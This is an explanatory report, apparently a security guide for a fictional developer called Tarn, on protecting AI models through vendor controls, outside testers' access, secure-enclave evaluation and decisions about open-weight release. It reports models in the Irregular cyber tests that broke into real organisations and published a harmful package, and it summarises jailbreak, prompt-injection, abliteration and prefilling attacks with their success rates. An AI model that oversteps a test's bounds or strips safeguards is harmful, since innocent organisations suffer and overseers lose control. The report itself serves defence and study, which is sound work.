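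Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to The Next Web, Anthropic had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the vendor's environment. The other details come mainly from Bloomberg's source, who supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. One member of the group reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group knew Anthropic's habits with earlier models from the breach at Mercor, the data supplier, and used them to guess the model's online address. The group was reportedly not using the model for hacking. Anthropic has since revoked the access, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC.

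Jeff Brown, an adviser quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), blamed a contractor, predictable web addresses and shared credentials for the unauthorized access. If he is right, the protection relied partly on a hidden address, the kind of secrecy Kerckhoffs warned against.

Each approved partner can also give many people access to the model. Suppose that forty partners each give access to fifty employees and contractors, for a total of 2,000 people. If each person has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of sharing access, the chance that at least one does is about 86 per cent. A developer that restricts a model should therefore approve individual users as well as companies. Each user needs a personal account tied to one device, and the developer should check the accounts in use against the approved names every day. This takes work from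 every partner, and large companies will object, but it's hard to see how else Anthropic could notice an uninvited user whose requests look ordinary.

The restriction still had some value. A small group, rather than everyone, had access to the model for a few weeks, and Anthropic could cut the group off because the weights had stayed on machines that it or its partners controlled. Anthropic was lucky that the group had no interest in hacking.

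### Whether the vendor needs the data

Before giving a vendor access to data, Tarn's staff should ask whether the vendor needs it. Artificial data is often enough for testing, and when intruders took Notion's artificial test data, no customer was harmed. If the vendor needs real conversations, it may not need every part of them. For example, a firm can label messages by topic without seeing account numbers, although names will still appear in the text.

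Data shared with vendors needs a deletion date. If Tarn sends a vendor 1,000 conversations a day and deletes each after 30 days, a thief would find 30,000 of them, rather than the 365,000 that would build up over a year without deletion. Most of the traces in Cursor's shared folder were from the previous year.

Tarn can partly test a vendor's promise not to keep data by running a job on an invented conversation and checking the next day whether the account still lists the file. This would reveal forgotten batch files like those Qiao described, but not copies in the vendor's own logs or backups. Strict settings can rule out useful services. At Fireworks, the no-retention setting blocks batch jobs and any upload that requires storage.

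### Narrowing and expiring keys

Each vendor should have a separate key for each job, so that Tarn can cancel one without disabling the others. Least privilege here means a key that opens one folder and expires when the job ends. Tarn's inference provider, for example, needs to fetch weights only when Tarn releases a model. If Tarn does this every month and the key works for six hours each time, the key is live for 72 hours a year, less than 1 per cent of the time.

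Renewing keys by hand is tedious when they expire often, and people soon start asking for keys that last longer. Automatic renewal removes that work, but it also lets an intruder who controls the vendor's systems renew the key.

### Restricting where a key works

Tarn can also restrict each key to the vendor's network addresses, a kind of rule its storage in North lacks. Cursor has since added such restrictions with all its service providers that allow them. They would probably have blocked the theft from its shared folder if the intruder was working from an outside machine.

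A rule that allows access from the vendor's whole network wouldn't have helped against an intruder inside that network, and on 24 October somebody was running an unauthorised job on Fireworks's own development machines. The rule should therefore name only the few machines that do the customer's work. Vendors that rent cloud machines may change addresses every day. If so, Tarn can ask the vendor to route all its traffic through a fixed gateway, which costs the vendor a little money and lets both companies monitor that traffic in one place.

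### Removing secrets from records

Software that records an AI agent's work should remove credentials before it saves anything, because copies of the record spread to backups, analysts and vendors, and cleaning all of them is much harder. Filters can recognise keys from many services by their standard length or opening, but they miss more ordinary passwords, which have no such pattern. If users paste 10,000 secrets into an agent over a year and a filter catches 99 per cent, 100 remain in the records.

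Tarn should therefore scan a dataset again before sharing it. When a scan finds a live credential, Tarn should delete the text and have the credential's owner cancel it. An overcautious filter also removes harmless strings that look like keys, such as file hashes, from the training data. For records of coding work, that seems a small loss. Cursor has added secret scanning to its code repositories and is extending it to other internal data.

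### Noticing valid but unusual use

David reports that Uber had built the cloud environment for its vendor and that its alerts never fired. The intruder had logged in with valid credentials, and a system that checks only for failed logins or known malware cannot distinguish that from the vendor's normal work.

A better alert compares each key's use with its own history. Suppose a vendor normally reads about 2,000 files a night from the same two addresses. Tarn could set an alert for more than 4,000 files in a day, for any new address, or for a request to list folders that the vendor never opens. These alerts would catch most bulk copying but miss a thief who takes 1,500 files a night from one of the vendor's usual machines. Tarn could also have the system suspend a key automatically when it crosses a limit. This would stop a theft overnight, but it would occasionally interrupt a large, legitimate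 job.

Decoys can catch some of the patient thieves. Tarn can put a fake credential in the shared folder. The credential opens nothing, but it sends an alarm when anybody tries it. No legitimate program needs to use it, so false alarms are rare. A thief who searches stolen records for credentials, as Cursor's intruder seems to have done, may well try the decoy along with the real ones.

### Rehearsing the cut-off

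Notion disconnected from Fireworks overnight, but a company that has never practiced this may not know where all the vendor's keys are or what will stop working without them. Cursor temporarily switched off services "well beyond what the evidence required", which disrupted some of its features. That was a reasonable precaution in an emergency, but a company that has rehearsed can be more selective about what it switches off.

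Tarn can rehearse cutting off a vendor's access by choosing a quiet hour, cancelling every key that the vendor holds, and recording how long it takes and what breaks. Someone then tries the old keys from outside to confirm that they no longer work. The rehearsal should also cover keys that Tarn has stored with the vendor. Cancelling the vendor's keys to Tarn doesn't cancel these, so they have to be replaced at whichever service issued them.

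If Tarn lost its inference provider, it could not serve its customers. A second provider on standby would keep the model running but would also hold another copy of the weights. Tarn could instead sign a contract with a second provider and upload the weights only in an emergency, which would interrupt service for a few hours. That seems the better choice, since the weights are Tarn's main asset and its customers can tolerate the wait.

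Tarn should save the access logs and a list of the files before deleting anything at the vendor. Notion deleted its data on 4 November, two days before it heard that customers' conversations might be involved, and then had to analyse a dataset that Fireworks supplied.

### SOC 2 reports and questionnaires

Large customers usually ask a vendor for a SOC 2 report before they sign a contract. In this report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on whether the vendor's controls meet criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security, and the vendor can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report is much better evidence because the accountant also assesses whether the controls worked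 over a period, often six or twelve months.

The useful part of a SOC 2 report, often called a certificate, is the long description behind the accountant's opinion. The vendor decides which systems the report covers. A report on the service that customers use could leave out research machines like those the intruder reached at Fireworks on 24 October, as well as the cloud company that hosts them. Tarn should read the list of exceptions, where the accountant found that a control had failed, and the list of duties that the vendor assumes its customers will carry out. Deleting old batch files, for example, belongs on the list of customer duties.

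Accountants usually test samples. If 2 per cent of a vendor's accounts belong to people who have left and the accountant checks 25 at random, the sample has about a 60 per cent chance of including none of those accounts. A vendor can therefore have a fair number of forgotten accounts and still receive a clean report. The report also covers a period that has ended, and an engineer can create a key with excessive permissions the next day.

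A customer can ask anything in a questionnaire, but the vendor supplies the answers, often through a sales team working through hundreds of questionnaires. Specific questions are more useful than general ones because somebody has to check the facts to answer them. Every vendor will say yes to "Do you protect customer data?", but answering "Which of your machines can read our folder, and who hosts them?" requires somebody to look. A customer may be able to hold the vendor legally to its written answers, but this won't undo a leak.

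| What Tarn wants to know | SOC 2 Type 2 report | Questionnaire | Tarn's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the vendor close leavers' accounts? | Yes, from a sample | The vendor's word | Not possible |
| Does the vendor keep Tarn's files? | Only if the accountant tested this | The vendor's word | Partly, with an invented file |
| Does Tarn's key work from other networks? | No | The vendor may not know | Yes, in minutes |
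| Can the key open other folders? | No | The vendor may not know | Yes, in minutes |

The paperwork can help Tarn reject a careless vendor, and many of Tarn's customers will insist on seeing it. But Tarn can test the keys it has issued without the vendor's permission, and an engineer can do that in an afternoon.

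## Giving outside testers and researchers access

Unlike vendors, who get access to do a job for the developer, outside testers get it to find problems the developer has missed, such as an unreleased model's ability to help somebody build a weapon. Testers find more problems when they can see more of the model, but more access also lets a dishonest tester, or anyone who steals a tester's credentials, steal more.

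### Degrees of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three broad kinds. Testers with black-box access can query the model and read its answers. Grey-box access also lets them see part of what happens inside the model, and white-box access lets them see all of it. The table divides access more finely.

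| Access | What a tester can learn | What a thief could take |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | How the model behaves towards customers | Use of an unreleased model, and answers for training an imitation |
| Queries with safeguards off | What the model could do for someone who got round its safeguards | Use of a model that refuses very little |
| Fine-tuning | Abilities that a little extra training brings out | Use of a version trained to do harm, and the examples that made it |
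| Internal activations | Hidden behaviour that the answers don't show | Details of the design, and possibly some of the weights |
| Full weights | Anything the tester has the time and computers to study | The model itself, permanently |

When a model refuses an ordinary query, the tester can't tell whether the model is unable to answer or is only declining to. A developer can help by switching off the filters that screen prompts and answers, or by supplying a "helpful-only" version that it hasn't trained to refuse. Someone who stole the tester's login could use that version to plan an attack, but only until the developer closed the account.

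Testers who can only read answers also miss rare ones. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. Some developers have therefore shown testers log-probabilities, which indicate how likely the model was to choose each token. A tester can use these to calculate the chance of a particular answer without waiting for it to appear.

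The scores behind these probabilities can also reveal the model's width, *h*, which is part of its design. A language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary by multiplying a much shorter list of *h* internal numbers by a fixed table of weights. Every set of scores is therefore a mixture of the same *h* patterns. If the width is 8,000, someone who collects 10,000 complete sets will find that only about 8,000 of them are linearly independent. Rounding the scores, or showing only the highest few, makes the width harder to find.

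Testers who can fine-tune a model on their own examples get a better estimate of what a determined user could get out of it. This matters most if customers will be able to fine-tune the model too. The weights can stay on the developer's servers, but the tester ends up with examples that undo the model's safety training, which would be useful to an attacker.

Activations are the numbers a model computes while turning a prompt into an answer. Testers can search them for signs that a model has a backdoor or is deliberately doing badly on a test. Anthropic, for example, needed this kind of access for its classifier for backdoors the company had planted. But Charnock and colleagues point out that researchers have also used such access to reconstruct parts of a model. In January 2026, they knew of no outside testers who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

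Outsiders hardly ever receive the full weights of a leading closed model. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the evaluators who do receive them tend to have close ties to the developer, often as employees.

Time can limit a test as much as access does. Outside testers had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is long enough to run existing tests but seldom long enough to design new ones. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that more data or computing power can make some audits possible when a company won't give more access. But even seeing all the training data doesn't help much in auditing for backdoors.

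### The incidents linked to Irregular

Developers worry mainly that a tester will leak something. In the summer of 2026 they learned that tests could also harm companies uninvolved in the testing. Irregular, the security firm that later tested GPT-6 Astra, runs simulated networks in which a model must break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did. In a few runs, models from four developers broke into the systems of real organisations.

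| Developer | Date of statement | What happened | The developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Models gained access to three organisations' systems | A misunderstanding with Irregular |
| OpenAI | 4 August | A model broke into a website and used credentials it found to operate it | A misconfigured test environment |
| Meta | 5 August | A model broke into another company | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
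| Google | 18 September | A model broke into three companies in May | Its partner has since changed its testing processes |

Anthropic has given the fullest account. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a harmful package on PyPI. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The third model broke into a company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

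OpenAI (2026) described a single website that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's own data. In a much shorter public statement, quoted by Willison, Meta's spokesperson said that Irregular's mistake had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet". Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source who said the model changed the other company's internal systems. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Google was the last company to confirm its incidents, of which there were three.

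Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the disclosures to one issue in one test scenario. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name without noticing that it matched a real web address, and internet access was on by mistake. This explanation fits OpenAI's incident and Anthropic's most serious one. It doesn't fully explain Anthropic's other two, which didn't depend on the name and which Anthropic says involved different scenarios. All three of Anthropic's incidents did involve the open internet connection.

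The companies also describe the cause differently. OpenAI and Meta blame a faulty setup, while Anthropic says each side misunderstood what the other had arranged. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Irregular says realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, since real attackers use the internet. Even if that is true, someone still has to check whether the connection is on, which would have taken a minute by trying to open a public web page from the test machine.

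Reading a sample of the records would probably not have revealed the problem. With only six such runs among 141,006, a reviewer who read a random 1 per cent would have had about a 6 per cent chance of seeing any of them. Automatic alerts are difficult too, because a test of hacking skill consists almost entirely of suspicious activity. Irregular says most monitoring tools flag permitted attacks along with unauthorised ones. Looking for any traffic that leaves the test network is easier, because in a sealed test there should be none.

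The models ran without the filters and monitoring that protect the public versions. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what happened. Developers have good reason to switch them off for a test, but then the sealed network is the only protection left. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how the company authorises reduced safeguards. For Tarn, one sensible rule would be that nobody can switch off the safeguards until a second person has tried, and failed, to reach the internet from the test machine.

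None of the developers is known to have lost weights or secrets. Anthropic's tests ran on machines with no access to its sensitive systems, and Irregular has no evidence that anyone breached a customer's systems. The victims were organisations that had never agreed to take part. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### Several developers, one tester

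Few firms can do this work. 凤凰网科技's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, describes Irregular as a three-year-old company in Tel Aviv and names only METR and Apollo Research as comparable organisations. Developers that choose their testers separately can therefore easily end up with the same one, and with the same mistakes. This is a smaller version of the problem of forty links that all depend on one provider. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) similarly concludes that one faulty test environment is a supplier management problem, whereas four developers losing control of their models would reveal something about what AI can do.

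A tester that works for several developers is also an attractive target, because an intruder might find keys to their unreleased models, some with safeguards off, and records of what each model can do and where its defences fail. Secrets can also leak without a break-in. Charnock and colleagues note that people who test for several companies may unintentionally carry what they learn from one to another.

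Sharing a tester had one advantage that summer. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular warned OpenAI two days later. If each developer had used a different firm with the same fault, each would have had to find it alone. The public found out more slowly. In August, Irregular declined to tell The Record whether other clients were affected (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*), and Google's incidents became public six weeks later.

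A developer can't do much about the shortage of testers, but it can ask a tester that also works for other developers to keep each client's keys and records on separate machines and, where possible, to assign different staff to each client. The contract should also require the tester to report any fault it finds in another client's tests that could affect this developer too. The tester can do that without naming the other client.

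### Ways to arrange access

Developers and testers can choose from several arrangements, and often combine them.

| Arrangement | Deepest access it suits | Who can see the tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the developer's premises | Activations, or weights that never leave | Usually the developer | Testers depend on their host |
| Supervised remote access | Fine-tuning and some activations | The developer | A stolen login works from anywhere |
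| Secure enclave | In principle, any | Only the tester | Slow to agree and set up |
| Vetted staff | Any, combined with another arrangement | Depends on the other arrangement | Doesn't prevent honest mistakes |
| Government institute's own facility | In principle, full weights | Only the institute, if it has the weights | Another copy to protect |

The developer can have testers work on its premises, with a room, a machine that it controls and an escort, as companies in other industries do for auditors. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further and promised to embed independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that testers who work inside a company on its terms may come to see their job as the company sees it. A fixed contract that the company can't cancel because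 of a bad result would reduce that risk but not remove it.

**Remote access** keeps the weights on the developer's servers and gives testers an interface that offers more than customers get. Accounts can close automatically on an agreed date, and the server can log every request. But the logs also show the developer exactly what the testers asked, which some testers can't accept. If their questions end up in training data, the next model may do well on the test without being any safer. One study that Trask and colleagues cite found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that most proposals for secure testing protect only the model's owner.

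Background checks, confidentiality agreements and separate duties for each tester make theft less likely. They would not have helped at Irregular, where nobody is known to have meant harm.

Two government institutes, Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have had some of the deepest access. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the institutes several versions of their safeguards, details of how the safeguards work, and lists of known weaknesses. A government facility could hold a copy of a model's weights on isolated machines, but this would create a second place from which spies could try to steal them.

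Official testers make mistakes too. In July 2026 AISI gave models internet access so that they could fetch tools, but did not tell them what they were allowed to do with it. According to OpenAI, AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The problem was found much sooner than Irregular's open connection, which went unnoticed for about three months.

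### Testing in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a machine that uses confidential computing to keep its contents secret from whoever owns it. If a developer puts its model in the enclave and a tester adds the questions, the test can run without either seeing the other's secrets.

OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and AISI in 2024. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the test took under two hours once setup was complete. But the model was GPT-2, whose weights have been public since 2019, and the dataset was a sample of five rows, so neither side risked anything valuable.

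In November 2026 Trask and colleagues published the first such test of a leading company's private model. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The testers were AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, and MLCommons, an industry group that maintains benchmarks. They used questions that no model had ever seen, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions. The method has four main steps:

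1. Each side checks the enclave's attestation to confirm that it is running the software they agreed on.
2. Each side submits its code for the other's approval. It may hide parts of the code, but only if those parts use functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
3. Both sides send their secrets to the enclave in encrypted form.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

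The pilot fell short of this plan in the second step. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only approved functions would have taken too much work, so some of Google's code went in without inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted.

An enclave also protects the user only if the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against them. In this pilot Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that verified the attestation, so the testers still had to trust Google a good deal. They could have used another company's cloud, but Google would then have had to send its weights to a competitor's building, where somebody might attempt a physical attack like TEE.fail.

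Legal agreements and code review caused more delay than the encryption did, though standard contracts and reusable code could shorten both. The pilot used one GPU, while the largest models need many, and nobody has yet shown the same protection across a whole cluster. The testers saw only the model's answers, so the pilot did more to protect the questions than to expand the testers' access. In principle, the same method could also run approved code that examines the model's activations.

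### What the EU's code asks

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding access to a model, were due to start on 2 August 2026.

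A company that signs this chapter must get qualified independent evaluators to assess its models for the most serious risks. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI safety, lists two exceptions: the company has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or it can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort. The evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality rules, and the company must give them adequate access, which may include activations, log-probability scores, the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

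The code does not specify how much access is enough in a given case. It refers to "best practice", the "state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, and Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including with safeguards off, and written reasoning | Standing instructions, topics in the training data, how well the safeguards work | At least 20 working days | Best practice |
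| AL2 | Also fine-tuning and log-probabilities | Also how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 working days | State of the art |
| AL3 | Also activations and full control over fine-tuning | Also full internal reports and the contents of datasets | More than 20 working days | More innovative |

This is the researchers' interpretation, and regulators may disagree. The 20-day figure comes from the code, which describes it as appropriate for most tests. Irregular says a batch of its tests usually takes 48 to 72 hours. A developer could meet the code's standard with several such batches, but a tester with two days has little time to check whether a fictional company's name belongs to someone.

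### Security as a reason to refuse

Researchers object that a developer can refuse any request for access by citing security, and that outsiders can't check whether the reason is genuine. A company that expects an embarrassing result has an obvious motive to limit testers' access and give security as the reason. Developers choose who gets access and in what form, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that researchers who probe models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. Some want a legal safe harbour to protect people who test in good faith.

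Developers reply that the danger is real. Trask and colleagues, about half of whom work at Google, explain that weights are an enormous investment and could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Supervising testers also takes time from security staff, who may be in short supply. Since the summer of 2026, developers can add that even a specialist firm may fail to contain a test.

Security is a strong reason to refuse outside testers a copy of the weights, because a theft can't be undone and testers can answer most of the same questions through other arrangements. A tester's fourth week exposes little that the first didn't, so security is a poor reason to refuse more time. A developer that refuses because longer tests delay releases should say that its reason is commercial.

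The hard cases are in between. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" and unlikely to pose significant security risks. They want testers to have more access and don't have to defend a company's network, so a developer may reasonably be more cautious. But a developer that already sells fine-tuning will struggle to explain why a named tester on a supervised account is more dangerous than a customer. Its best answer would be that customers' versions keep their filters on.

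A developer that refuses a request for access should explain in writing which asset the access would expose, how, and what it can offer instead. The tester can then dispute the explanation, and a regulator can check it. If Tarn won't let its tester see activations, for example, it could run the tester's code on its own machines and send back the results, provided the tester lets Tarn read the code.

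## Releasing weights, code and research

A developer may refuse to give its testers one model's weights but publish another's for anyone to download. Suppose Tarn keeps its main model private but wants to release a smaller one trained on much the same data. Its staff need to know what strangers could do with the smaller model, and whether having it would help them attack the main one.

### What the weights give an attacker

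People who attack a model through a company's service leave records, and the company can close their accounts. Someone who has the weights can keep trying in private. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) tested jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its training taught it to refuse, on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Another AI model wrote fake conversations leading up to each harmful request. Ten attempts per request produced a substantially harmful answer to 40 per cent of 50 requests, and a hundred attempts raised this to 90 per cent. A service that blocked users after ten attempts would have prevented more than half of the successes achieved with a hundred.

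An attacker can also compute attacks from the model's internals. The usual method repeatedly works out which changes to a prompt would make the desired answer more likely and keeps the best one, eventually producing a string of odd-looking text. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used this method for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in emails or web pages that an AI agent will read. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the computed strings succeeded about 24 per cent of the time, compared with about 45 per cent for attacks that another AI model wrote and improved without seeing any internals. In a further test, choosing the changes at random worked about as well as computing them. Access to the internals seems to help less with this kind of attack than one would expect.

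People who have the weights can also remove the model's safeguards altogether. They can fine-tune it on examples of harmful answers. They can use abliteration, which finds and deletes the internal pattern that accompanies refusals, or prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer so that it carries on from there. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) points out that attackers are likely to try abliteration and prefilling first, because they take fewer resources than fine-tuning. Most people don't need to do any of this themselves, because they can download a model that has already been modified. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, found thousands of "uncensored" or abliterated models on Hugging Face, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss.

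### Whether attacks carry over to closed models

Attackers can test attacks on an open-weight model and then use the successful ones against a closed model. How well an attack transfers depends heavily on its type.

Computed attack strings rarely work on models other than the one they were computed for. Hofer and colleagues tested strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B against closed models. The strings succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attackers who could query GPT-5 directly succeeded more often, in about 5 per cent of attempts, and for 30 per cent of the tasks at least one of four separate searches found a working attack.

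Attacks in ordinary language work on other models much more often than computed strings do. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that jailbreaks built on Qwen3-8B succeeded 64 per cent of the time on OpenAI's o4-mini and 71 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for computed strings. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks developed on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded less often, at 21 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30 per cent on GPT-4.1 and 36 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

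The *ContextualJailbreak* researchers took the 40 fake conversations that had worked best on gpt-oss-120b and replayed them word for word on five closed models.

| Closed model | Substantially harmful answers, out of 40 | Complete refusals, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 28 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 25 |

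With only 40 attacks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55 to 82 per cent for GPT-5 and from about 9 to 32 per cent for Opus. The scores also came from an AI judge, gpt-oss-120b itself, and nobody checked them by hand. The way attacks are scored can change a result a great deal. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes attacks moved between generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models. The attacks produced harmful content 1.4 to 7.9 per cent of the time but avoided a refusal up to 52 per cent of the time. An earlier version of the paper reported the higher figures as the success rate.

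The strength of the practice model's defences also matters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. When the researchers replayed attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1 per cent worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the 44 attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models. An attack that gets past strong safeguards probably exploits a weakness that many models share. This may explain why gpt-oss-120b, which refused every plain harmful request in one of the *ContextualJailbreak* tests, was so useful for practice. Its family connection to GPT-5 is a weaker explanation, because the same attacks worked equally well on Google's model.

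Attacks can still transfer more easily between models in the same family. Hofer and colleagues also computed strings meant to work across many tasks. These succeeded 47.5 per cent of the time on Qwen3-4B and 36 per cent on the larger Qwen3-32B, but rarely worked on other companies' models. The Gemma results suggest that this effect can weaken from one generation to the next. Tarn's two models would share most of their training, so Tarn should assume that attacks will transfer between them until it has tested this. None of these studies covers a closed model as recent as GPT-6 Astra.

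### Why nobody can recall a release

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) calls release "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't take them back. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that publishes open-weight models itself.

When a company finds a fault in a model it hosts, it can replace the model for everyone at once. With open weights, a correction reaches only the people who choose to install it, and many don't. Only four of the flagged text classifier's 24 descendants, for example, had moved to a safer format. People usually want bugs in their software fixed, but someone who uses a model to write malware has every reason to refuse an improved safeguard and keep the version that helps.

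Deleting the original download doesn't remove copies from other sites or from people's own machines. Licence terms are also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

Governments had started to consider restrictions by the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the immediate cause of the industry's open letter was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed almost as well as the leading American ones. There were reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

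The letter Microsoft published, dated 24 July, asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". Besides warning of the danger of relying on a few closed models, it argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. The signatories add that when many people can examine a model, they can find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software.

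Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July, in a statement on the company's website, that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States, and he thinks whether the weights are open is irrelevant to that. His second fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, and he thinks open weights may add to this risk. But he says banning American businesses from using open weights wouldn't help, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

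He instead proposes keeping advanced chips from China, stopping the large-scale copying of models through their answers, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

| Question | The letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Should governments ban open-weight models? | No | No |
| Can a developer control weights after release? | No | No |
| Do open weights widen access and give customers more control? | Yes | Yes |
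| Do they increase competition? | Yes | Yes, at least for some uses |
| How should governments deal with improper copying? | With targeted legal and commercial rules | The same way |
| Do open weights make safeguards easier to develop? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Does wide access help defenders more than attackers? | It broadens defence | Not necessarily, and in biology perhaps the reverse |
| What protection is needed? | Open testing, and rules tied to demonstrated harm | Compulsory tests before release |

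The last row contains the main practical disagreement. Rules made only after demonstrated harm will come too late for the model that caused it, because nobody can withdraw that model. If developers must pass tests before release, somebody has to decide which tests count, and a strict regulator could block useful models to prevent a harm that would never have happened.

### How the security arguments hold up

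The evidence on Kimi K3 supports both sides. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the best closed American models, run with their safeguards off. K3 never achieved full control using any of 41 flaws in the engine behind the Chrome browser, while the best closed models did so with an average of 20. In a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, K3 reached step 17 on average and the closed models reached step 28.5. But K3 took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

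So in July, a defender with full use of the best closed models was well ahead of an attacker with K3. That weakens the letter's claim that defenders need open weights to keep up. Defenders need capable models, and open weights matter most when a closed provider won't serve them, as Hugging Face discovered during its own investigation. The comparison is less reassuring for small businesses with poor defences, because K3 was already good enough to attack them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by six months to a year. If that gap persists, an open-weight model could break into a network like Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's simulated networks, during 2027.

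The letter is right that outsiders find weaknesses in open models. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested eight open-weight models in 2025 and got past their safeguards in 26 to 93 per cent of longer conversations, depending on the model. But the comparison with open-source software fails when it comes to repair, because users can add a filter to their own copy of a model but nobody can impose one on an attacker's copy.

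Amodei's strongest example is biology. He argues that a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. He offers this as a reason to test, not as a measured result. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The score doesn't show that the model could help someone build a working weapon, but it suggests that open models don't lag much in this kind of knowledge.

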